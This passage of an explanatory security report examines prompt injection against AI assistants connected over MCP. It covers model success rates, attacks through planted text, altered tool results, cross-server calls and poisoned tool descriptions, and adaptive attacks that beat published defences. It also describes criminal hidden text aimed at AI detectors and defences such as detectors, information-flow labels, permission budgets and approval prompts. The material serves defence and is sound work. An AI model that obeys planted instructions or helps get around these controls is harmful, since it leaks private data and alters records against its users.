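| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | 87.4–95.4% |

The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap too much to rank the two models, but the gap between the top five and the bottom two is far too large to be chance. A company that lets staff choose any model for the same assistant could multiply its risk several times, even if permissions stay the same.

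Newer models usually resist planted instructions better, but not always. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. Moonshot's rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An administrator should repeat any test after a model update, even one that improves the model at everything else.

Developers also publish their own results. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's 7 October figures, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, where the attacker writes to the model as a user, and 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rates were therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded hundreds of times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in OpenAI's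 tests of the earlier GPT-5.6. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a company whose assistant reads customers' tickets.

Anthropic's results show how much an agent's resistance to planted instructions depends on its task. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. In the browser, the reported figure was 31% before safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the largest safety gains for agents were in resisting planted instructions, across coding, browsing and controlling a computer's screen.

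Two more releases followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reported that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also warned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A model's average across tests can improve while one kind of attack, which is all an attacker needs, becomes easier.

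### Tests on MCP agents

Most benchmarks connect tools to the model directly. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested whether the Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself makes attacks easier. They ran 847 scenarios with three models, once through MCP servers and once through ordinary function calls that did the same work. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it.

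The breakdown by type of attack is more useful than the total:

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted text in a file or record | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Altered result from a tool | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Text from one server that causes a call to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |

A plausible cause of the largest increase is that the protocol doesn't show the model which server each passage in the conversation came from or keep the servers' data apart. With one server under the attacker's control, the attack success rate rose from 47.8% when that was the only server to 78.3% when there were five. Pellworth's assistant uses four.

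The increase for ordinary planted text is harder to explain, because the model should receive nearly the same words either way. Part of it may come from how the researchers' test servers presented the text. Maloyan and Namiot summarise the increase as 23–41%, although their breakdown ranges from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The three models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are several generations old. The experiment is reasonable evidence that adding servers increases risk, but weak evidence that MCP doubles that risk for a current model.

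Instructions planted in tool descriptions have worked at least as well as those planted in tool results. Huang and colleagues summarise MCPTox, a benchmark that tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases, using poisoned descriptions based on 45 live MCP servers. The most vulnerable, OpenAI's o1-mini, followed the planted instructions 72.8% of the time, and every model openly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. These models are old too, but their low refusal rates may have a simple cause. Applications present a tool's description as part of the tool, so the model has little indication that the text could be malicious.

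### Training the model to ignore planted text

A developer can train a model to resist planted instructions by giving it ordinary tasks with instructions hidden in web pages, emails and tool results. The developer rewards the model when it finishes the user's task and penalises it when it follows the hidden instructions. After enough examples, the model becomes less likely to obey instructions from those sources, including instructions it has never seen.

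Training probably explains much of the progress in the developers' results, since it changes the model that every customer uses. It also requires no setup by the customer. But a planted instruction could still succeed, because the model still reads it and may act on it. Training may also generalise poorly. A model trained to resist a command in a web page may still follow the same command in an outage review under an engineer's name.

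Training a model to resist planted instructions is difficult in incident work because the assistant should carry out some of the requests in tickets. The model has to learn which requests fall within the job the user gave it, and planted text that looks like a repair is hard to distinguish from a legitimate request.

### Marking outside content

The application's developer can also label outside text before the model reads it. Microsoft calls its version *spotlighting*, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The application might put a boundary around a customer's complaint, or insert an unusual character between its words, and tell the model not to treat the marked text as instructions. The inserted character is harder to imitate than a boundary, because an attacker who guesses the boundary's closing symbol can make the complaint appear to end early.

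Marking is cheap, and the company can add it without retraining a model, but it fails if the model ignores the mark. Maloyan and Namiot tried a related measure, a standing instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. The success rate of attacks across servers fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. An assistant that still obeys almost half the attacks isn't safe to connect to private incidents. Supabase's warnings around query results and Tenet's instruction to distrust tool output had the same limitation.

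The application also has to identify which text to mark. Pellworth's support desk could mark everything a customer writes, but once an engineer pastes a customer's words into a timeline, the application would have to mark the whole timeline or none of it.

### Scanning content with a detector

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads outside content and estimates whether it contains an attack. The application can then remove the text, stop the agent or ask the user. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is one example. Anthropic's safeguards for its browser agent also include scanning. In its tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted the share of attacks that succeeded:

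| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards prevented only about one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.5, while the improved ones prevented more than four in five. A buyer therefore learns very little from hearing that a product "has injection detection". With the improved safeguards, the weakest of the three models did much better than the strongest did without safeguards, so a good detector can matter more than the choice between models from one developer.

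Detectors do worst against text that resembles normal work, such as the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in server logs. These contain no strange command to detect, and a detector that flagged every suggested repair would flag most of a company's incident records.

Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose Pellworth's assistant reads 10,000 tickets and error reports a month and ten contain planted instructions. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be a real attack. If staff grew tired of checking and told the assistant to ignore the alarms, the detector would provide no protection.

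A detector that uses a language model can itself be a target. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes programs that its researchers found in March on Cloudflare's own hosting service. The programs contained hidden text meant to persuade Cloudflare's AI detection systems that the code was safe. The researchers then added similar text to code they knew was malicious, to measure how much it changed various models' verdicts.

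### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported attacks on 12 published defences, including ones based on training, marking and detection. In their original tests, most of these defences had kept attack success rates near zero. The new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

The earlier results weren't false, but most inventors had tested their defences against fixed collections of known attacks. The paper criticises this practice because researchers on other machine-learning systems had found years earlier that it gives badly misleading results. A defence can learn to recognise the attacks in the collection. An adaptive attacker tests texts against the defence itself, observes how the system responds, and keeps whichever changes bring the attack closer to its goal. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published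 by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same criticism of agent benchmarks, whose tasks and attacks both stay fixed. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) at least states which of its tests use non-adaptive attacks.

How much this matters to Pellworth depends on what an attacker can see. Someone who emails a ticket to the support desk usually doesn't learn whether the assistant ignored the planted instructions or came close to following them, so refining the instructions is slow. But the attacker can practise on the same assistant in private, as Tenet did. Keeping the settings secret would do little more than slow this down.

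The 90% figure therefore poorly predicts how often planted instructions in a stranger's ticket will succeed, but it is strong evidence against relying on any of the 12 defences alone. Anthropic later reported a rate of 1.4%, which shows that training and scanning together can hold an adaptive attacker to a low success rate. That attacker was Anthropic's own and had 100 attempts per environment, and a stronger one might do better. Anthropic describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

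A defence can also fail against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it. One trained on hidden text in web pages may miss an old attack in a format that wasn't in its training data, such as an error report.

### What happens over many tries

An attacker who can open one ticket can open a hundred. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

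*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a success rate of 1% and 100 tries, *P* = 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%. The chance rises quickly for other rates as well:

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | More than 99.9% |

Cutting an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. This helps, especially if 1,000 strange tickets would attract attention and 100 wouldn't.

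Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 is the attack success rate after 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the same formula gives each one about a 0.13% chance of success. Comparing the 2.0% directly with another model's single-attempt rate would therefore overstate Opus 5's relative vulnerability.

Real tries are seldom independent, however, so an estimate that assumes independence can be too high or too low. Sending the same ticket 100 times to a model that answers consistently is closer to one try than to 100. Success rates also differ between situations. If an attack always works at 1% of companies and never works at the other 99%, the average success rate is 1%, but 100 tries against a randomly chosen company still have only a 1% chance of success.

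Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show this effect. VentureBeat reports that when the model controlled a computer's screen, attacks succeeded on the first try 17.8% of the time and within 200 tries in 78.6% of cases. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's success rate would exceed 99.9% after 36 tries. Instead, roughly a fifth of the cases resisted all 200 tries, while others failed early. In the coding environment, the attack success rate against the same model was 0%.

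However, the formula underestimates the chance of success if an attacker changes the text after each failure, because later tries are then more likely to work than the first. Pellworth can limit how many tickets an unknown sender may open and treat a detected attempt as a warning about that sender's other tickets. Neither measure works for logs, because a website has to record requests from anyone.

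### What criminals are known to have done

The attacks in these tests came from researchers, contestants and the programs they used. There is less evidence of criminals using such attacks, but that evidence grew during 2026.

The programs Cloudflare found in March are the clearest case connected with security work, because their writers were trying to deceive a system that looks for abuse. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for the technique. Ready-made tools would let people without the skill to write an attack send one to many companies.

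These reports establish that people outside research are attempting indirect prompt injection. They concern web pages and hosted code, and finding planted instructions on a website does not show that anyone lost money because of them. The known thefts of incident data used other methods. Attackers used stolen tokens to take data from Drift's customers, and others broke into DIVD's helpdesk by exploiting flaws in its software. No confirmed criminal case involves text planted in a ticket, an alert or an error report.

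That absence is only modestly reassuring. Stolen tokens worked at hundreds of companies in a few days, so criminals had little need for a less reliable method. A successful injection would also be easy to miss, because an investigator might mistake it for an employee's ordinary use of the assistant or a careless reply.

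## Which system designs limit the damage?

Training and detectors still leave an attacker some chance of misleading the model. A company can instead assume that planted text will sometimes work, and build the connection so that a misled assistant can do little harm. These designs make the assistant less useful because they limit what it can do.

### Separating the reader from the actor

A company can have a model read the tickets and a separate program make the changes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this arrangement in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs AI agents on software projects without supervision. The agent reads issues through a read-only MCP server. To post a comment, it must add a request to a queue. After the agent finishes, ordinary software rejects any type of change the project's owner hasn't allowed, enforces a limit such as three pull requests per run, and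 removes secrets and web addresses. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining requests, as GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains. The agent never holds the credentials for GitHub or the model.

GitHub's account of the architecture includes no attack success rate, so the case for it depends on reasoning about the design. The main drawback is that the agent can't react to the results of its own changes. For example, it couldn't restart a service, check whether it has recovered and then try something else.

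The separation also fails if the actor is another model that reads the first one's prose, as when Cursor ran the planted repair that Sentry's agent Seer had passed on. The reading model should therefore fill in a form with fixed choices instead of writing prose. Suppose Pellworth's form has four severity levels, eight products and a yes-or-no box for duplicates. It can be filled in 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 ways, so it carries at most 6 bits of information, which is too little for a command or a customer's address.

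One wrong choice can still do harm, for example if planted text makes the reader give an intrusion the lowest severity. Pellworth could let the form raise an incident's severity but never lower it. An attacker could then wake the engineers with false alarms, but that is less dangerous than causing them to miss an intrusion.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to give an agent no more than two of three properties in one session:

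- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened the third condition to include changes to systems or records. The rule therefore covers an agent that closes an incident, even if no data leaves the company.

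| Properties kept | What Pellworth's assistant could do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read tickets and private incidents, and draft replies | Sending or changing anything without approval |
| A and C | Answer tickets from public help pages | All incident data |
| B and C | Update incidents when an employee asks | Tickets, error reports and any timeline that quotes them |

The third option hardly suits incident data, because ordinary timelines contain customers' complaints and log entries. Meta suggests filtering data by author, but an engineer who pastes a complaint into a timeline will appear to be its author.

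An agent may switch from one pair to another during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Meta supports the rule with worked examples and reports no experiment. Its reasoning about data theft is as sound as Willison's. But Meta acknowledges that an agent following the rule can still give false answers. For example, an assistant with only A and B could tell Pellworth's on-call engineer that an intrusion is a planned test.

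### Blocking outbound traffic by default

A firewall can block every network destination except those an administrator has approved. On its own, this stops attacks that download a program from an unknown server or send data to one. Tenet recommends it after its Ghostjacking study and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, says that it "alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak". But it wouldn't have stopped Tenet's own attack through Cloudflare, in which the agent changed the company's DNS records over an approved connection. It also wouldn't stop leaks through ticket replies or images that load in an employee's browser, and it has to cover domain-name lookups as well as web pages.

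Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh* that a fixed list of destinations is bound to be either too loose or too strict. If an administrator approves a public website, the assistant can read its pages but can also leak data through the URLs it requests. Blocking the site prevents both. Pellworth should still block unknown destinations, since an assistant that works on incidents needs few of them.

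### Asking a person to approve each action

Many of these designs rely on a person to approve whatever the software can't judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment.

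A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and an engineer protecting a live service might be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain why the refusal rate fell as sessions went on. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

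Approval prompts often give users too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports evidently belong to both groups. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

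People do object more when they see the whole plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual requests. Some of that gap probably comes from users who preferred another approach, so it doesn't measure how well they spot attacks.

Asking for approval less often creates a different weakness, because approval covers only the actions that trigger a prompt. In the simulations reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded if the system had no limit on the total, and never succeeded if it had one. If Pellworth required approval only for closing ten incidents at once, planted text could have the assistant close nine at a time without triggering a prompt.

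A useful prompt would show the support worker that a reply is about to go to a customer and that it draws on a private incident. To do that, the software must track where the text came from.

### Fixing the plan before the model reads the ticket

*Information-flow control* means rules, enforced outside the model, on where data may go according to its source and sensitivity. It can also control which data may influence the assistant's decisions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, derives the plan from the user's request alone, as Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, explains. Suppose an engineer at Pellworth asks the assistant to summarise ticket 512 and send the summary to whoever is on call. A design of this kind would work as follows:

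1. A planning model receives the request and the list of tools, but no ticket. It writes the plan: fetch ticket 512, summarise it, look up the on-call engineer and send the summary.
2. Ordinary software fetches the ticket and stores it in a *variable*, a named container. The planning model sees the name and not the contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and writes the summary into another variable. Researchers call this the *quarantined* model.
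4. The software sends the contents of the second variable to the on-call engineer.

If the ticket contains planted instructions, the quarantined model may write a false summary, but it can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient. CaMeL also gives each value permissions that restrict where the software may send it.

The drawback is that the planning model can't revise its plan after seeing what a tool returned. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo.

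### Labels that travel with the data

Researchers at Microsoft built a more flexible system called FIDES. In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and its readers are those who may read both:

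readers(*result*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one incident, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against two rules. It allows an action with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if all the data behind the decision is trusted. It allows text to be sent only if every recipient is on the text's list of permitted readers. The model doesn't decide the result of either check, so more persuasive wording doesn't help an attacker get past them.

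With labels alone, the assistant would soon be able to do very little, because everything the planning model decides after reading one untrusted ticket also counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model read what a variable contains, but doing so rules out some actions for the rest of the session.

FIDES also has an intermediate option, in which the planning model sends the quarantined model a question with a few permitted answers. Costa and colleagues argue that a company may let a yes-or-no answer influence an action, because one bit is unlikely to contain an attack. That is reasonable for "does this email ask for a meeting?" but risky for "is this alert a false alarm?", because an intruder at Pellworth would need only a "yes".

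### What labels prevent and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either agent. The benchmark counted three successes against FIDES with the rules on, but the researchers found that these were misjudged or were messages the rules permitted.

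The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when no attack was present:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four groups, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for the ordinary agent with rules. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 handled variables more skilfully. A current model would probably do better still, but it couldn't complete the tasks that the rules forbid.

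Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons are unfair to the safe design. In a real product, the unprotected agent would stop for approval before each important action, but the comparisons allow it unlimited approvals without lowering its score and allow FIDES none. They therefore count approvals too. They built an agent, Prudentia, that takes the rules into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

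Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a document as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. This should reduce approval fatigue, but a user who endorses an email with planted text has approved every action the agent takes based on it.

Labels don't show whether text is true. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Someone who can observe the order of tool calls can also learn a little about private data.

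Companies can now try this approach in early products. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the software treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled tools as untrusted and private would be safer for incident data.

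Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that GitHub's MCP server can add to its results. It labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. A rule that uses these labels can stop the 2025 attack in which an issue in a public repository led an agent to publish private data. Pellworth shouldn't automatically label private incidents as trusted, because their timelines can include text written by strangers.

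### Narrowing permissions as calls are chained

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *permission laundering* for a series of permitted calls that together break a company's policy, such as reading a salary spreadsheet and emailing a summary of it to a mailing list.

ChainCaps is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. It gives each piece of data a *budget*, the set of places the data may still go. When a tool combines several inputs, the output keeps only the destinations that the tool and all the inputs allow:

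budget(*output*) = limit(*tool*) ∩ budget(*input 1*) ∩ … ∩ budget(*input n*)

If employees may view salaries on screen but not email them, the same rule applies to any summary that draws on those salaries. Each further step can remove permissions but never add them.

The researchers tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks. Attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without ChainCaps and 0% to 4.8% with it, while the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. These figures depend on the *manifests*, in which someone has to describe what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test, the quality of the manifests changed the results greatly:

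| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| Authors with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Authors without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

A hasty setup gave poor protection and blocked half the useful work. Pellworth would need manifests for four suppliers' tools and would have to update them whenever a supplier changed a tool.

Most of the attacks that still worked used the command line. For example, an agent could write a script containing private data and run it later, and the proxy would not detect the transfer. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues built for agents with a command line, addresses part of this problem. It runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and websites the command reads. It holds back file changes until it has checked them, and blocks any network request that would break the rules until the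 user approves it.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a loose sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, the agent needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task with Flowsh, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after reading the planted text. Flowsh would suit the coding agents that Tenet hijacked better than Pellworth's assistant, which has no command line.

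### A benchmark of security rules for MCP

Liu tested how much a system can prevent by strictly checking each MCP call. Liu's benchmark has eight rules. For example, a tool's description can't grant permission, approval can't replace a missing permission, and each approval works only once. Liu wrote 18 attacks and 25 harmless workflows and built two systems that enforce the rules.

With no checks on execution, all 18 attacks succeeded. With common precautions such as ownership checks and approval prompts, 11 did. Both of Liu's systems blocked all 18 and completed all 25 harmless workflows. The attacks were written to break the rules these systems enforce, so the perfect scores mainly show that the enforcement works correctly and can't be used to estimate how a real attacker would fare.

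The tests with real MCP servers are more informative, because they include transfers that the rules don't cover. Liu compared three kinds of control:

| Test | Permission check on each call | Budget for the whole session | Sealed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a permitted destination | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a harmless note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
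| Send a secret that the agent already knew | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

A permission check on each call fails the first test because, like a scope, it doesn't check where the text came from. The session budget works much like ChainCaps. Once the agent has read a secret, the budget blocks every later message to the outside, including the harmless note. With sealed data, the agent receives a reference to the secret instead of its text, so it can pass the secret only to approved places. But it also can't show the secret to an employee who is entitled to see it.

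Liu also ran live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. A DeepSeek model carried out the attacker's goal four times without controls. With controls, it made ten attempts, all of which the systems blocked. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol received the planted text in 141 of 144 sessions but never tried to obey it, so its sessions did not test the controls.

Strict checks lowered completion rates even without an attack. In a follow-up with three other models, agents completed 68 of 69 sessions without controls, but 60 of 68 and 59 of 67 under the two systems. Liu had derived the permissions from each task's known solution, which a company wouldn't have.

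### Three flow rules for Pellworth

Pellworth could start by labelling what its assistant reads:

| Source | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| A support ticket | Untrusted | All 50 employees and the customer who opened it |
| An error report | Untrusted | All 50 employees |
| An ordinary incident's timeline | Untrusted | All 50 employees |
| A private incident's timeline | Untrusted | Only people with access to that incident |
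| A chat message | Untrusted | Members of the channel |

Timelines and chat messages count as untrusted because employees paste strangers' text into them. These labels limit what the assistant does with its tools, but not what data the AI company receives.

The software between the assistant and the four systems would then enforce three rules:

1. The assistant may send text only to people who may read every source behind it. A web or image address counts as a place that anyone can read.
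2. The assistant may change an incident, a schedule or a routing rule only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. Otherwise an employee has to approve the change.
3. The assistant may send text only to a destination that the employee named.

Suppose a support worker asks the assistant to reply to ticket 512 and request any details the engineers will need. If the ticket is an ordinary complaint, the assistant reads it, writes the reply and sends it.

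Suppose the customer has planted an instruction in the ticket to include a private security incident. If the software fixes the plan in advance, the attack fails at once, because the quarantined model has no tool for fetching incidents. If the planning model instead reads the ticket itself and follows the instruction, the assistant can fetch the incident with the support worker's token, because she has been invited to it. Only she, the six members of the security team and the two administrators may read the incident.

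| Check | Ordinary ticket | Ticket with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Sources behind the reply | The ticket | The ticket and the private incident |
| People who may read the reply | 51 | 9 |
| Is the customer one of them? | Yes | No |
| Result | The software sends the reply | The software blocks the reply |

The first rule stops this reply even though the model was completely fooled. The second and third rules wouldn't have stopped it, because it changes no incident and goes to the customer the support worker named.

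### A useful request that the rules block

The same rule would block some legitimate replies. Suppose another customer asks whether last night's outage caused her failed bookings, and the support worker tells the assistant to check and answer her. The answer draws on the outage's timeline, which only employees may read, so the software would block even an acceptable reply such as "Yes, our service was down from 2:10 to 3:10."

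The support worker could read and approve that one sentence. Pellworth could also publish the times of each outage on a public status page, so the assistant could answer from the page without approval. The second solution is better for common questions because it adds no approval prompts.

The second rule has a bigger drawback. An overnight agent has to read logs to recognise a false alarm, and logs are untrusted, so the agent could no longer close any incident by itself. Pellworth would lose much of the benefit of running it overnight, but an intruder could no longer close an incident by writing a line in a log.

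### Why investigations are hard to plan in advance

An engineer who asks the assistant why dentists lost bookings this morning can't tell it which records to read, because each step of the investigation depends on the result of the one before. The assistant might find timeouts in the error tracker, then check the database, discover a slow query and look for the software release that introduced it. A plan written in advance would need a branch for every possible cause, and the faults that take longest to investigate are often ones nobody expected.

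Costa and colleagues call such work *data-dependent*. Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but 44% of its banking tasks, many of which require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES often blocked those tasks, as it was designed to. AgentDojo doesn't include incident investigations, but they are probably more like the banking tasks than the office ones, since an engineer often wants the assistant to find a remedy in a record and apply it.

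Pellworth could limit the assistant to read-only tools and give it no way to contact outsiders. The assistant could then follow any lead, and planted text could not make it change an incident or send data out of the company. The engineer would read its findings and start a new session to request the repair. This is slower and requires someone to be awake.

Planted text could still mislead the assistant into blaming a security setting for the fault, and the engineer might then ask for that setting to be weakened. The second rule would allow the change because her request counts as trusted. The assistant should therefore link each finding to the original record, so that she can check whether a stranger wrote the record before she acts.

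## Who can detect and repair each weakness?

Pellworth can't enforce its three flow rules alone, because other companies write most of the software between the assistant and the four systems. Five parties share the work of securing the connection:

- The protocol's *maintainers* write the MCP specification. They can require a check but can't make a developer build it.
- The *incident system's vendor* runs the database and usually the MCP server, so it controls the permissions and the record of each call.
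- The *agent's supplier* writes the application and its MCP client. It also stores the conversations and often the tokens.
- The *model's developer* trains the model, and may be the same company as the agent's supplier.
- The *customer* chooses which systems to connect, and with which accounts.

A party can repair a weakness if it can remove the cause. The others can only make an attack less likely or less harmful.

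| Weakness | Who can repair it | Who can only reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The MCP server has a flaw, such as one that mixes up customers | The vendor, or whoever maintains the server | The customer, by connecting accounts with fewer rights |
| The server accepts tokens meant for other systems | The vendor | The maintainers, by requiring the check |
| The credential covers too many records | The customer, if the vendor offers narrower permissions | The agent's supplier, by hiding tools |
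| Planted text steers the model | Nobody yet | All five, through training, labels, filters and narrower access |
| The application leaks data through an image or web address | The agent's supplier | The customer, by blocking unknown destinations |
| The assistant puts private data in a reply to an outsider | The customer, by withdrawing permission to reply | The agent's supplier, by showing the sources of each reply |
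| The operator of a connected tool turns it against users | Only the operator, who is the attacker | The agent's supplier, by asking again when a description changes, and the customer, by connecting fewer servers |
| Thieves take stored tokens | The agent's supplier | The vendor and the customer, by revoking them |

Pellworth has the most to lose from a leak but can repair only two of these eight weaknesses. For most of the others, it depends on suppliers, which may respond slowly, as Atlassian did over Rovo, or decline to fix the root cause, as Sentry did.

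Responsibility also depends on who runs the MCP server. If the vendor hosts it, the vendor can install a fix once for every customer. If Pellworth's engineers run copies on their own computers, each copy stays vulnerable until someone at Pellworth updates it.

### The OWASP MCP Top 10

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has drafted a list of the ten main risks in MCP systems. The list was still in beta in November 2026. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, asked how much the developer of an MCP server can do about each one. They assigned each risk to the server, to a *gateway* (a checkpoint that handles calls to several servers) or to the protocol. They then used four questions to grade how far a developer could trust the available control:

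1. Can a developer write an automated test that proves the control works?
2. Can an attacker get around it without finding a bug?
3. Does it work predictably within the server but fail against threats from outside?
4. Can an attacker get around it with new wording, or by exploiting the model's unpredictability?

Confidence is high for a control that passes the test and cannot be bypassed, medium for one that works only within the server, and low for one that new wording can defeat.

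| Risk | Where the main control belongs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exposed tokens and secrets | Server | High |
| 2. Permissions that grow over time | Server | High |
| 3. Poisoned tools | Protocol | Low |
| 4. Tampered software components | Server | Medium |
| 5. Commands built from untrusted input | Server | Medium |
| 6. Planted instructions | Protocol | Low |
| 7. Weak sign-in and permission checks | Server | High |
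| 8. Missing logs | Gateway | Medium |
| 9. Unapproved servers | Gateway | Medium |
| 10. Context shared too widely | Protocol | Low |

Server developers can therefore deal with five of the ten risks, but only three of them with high confidence. Of the other five, two need a gateway and three have no reliable control at either level.

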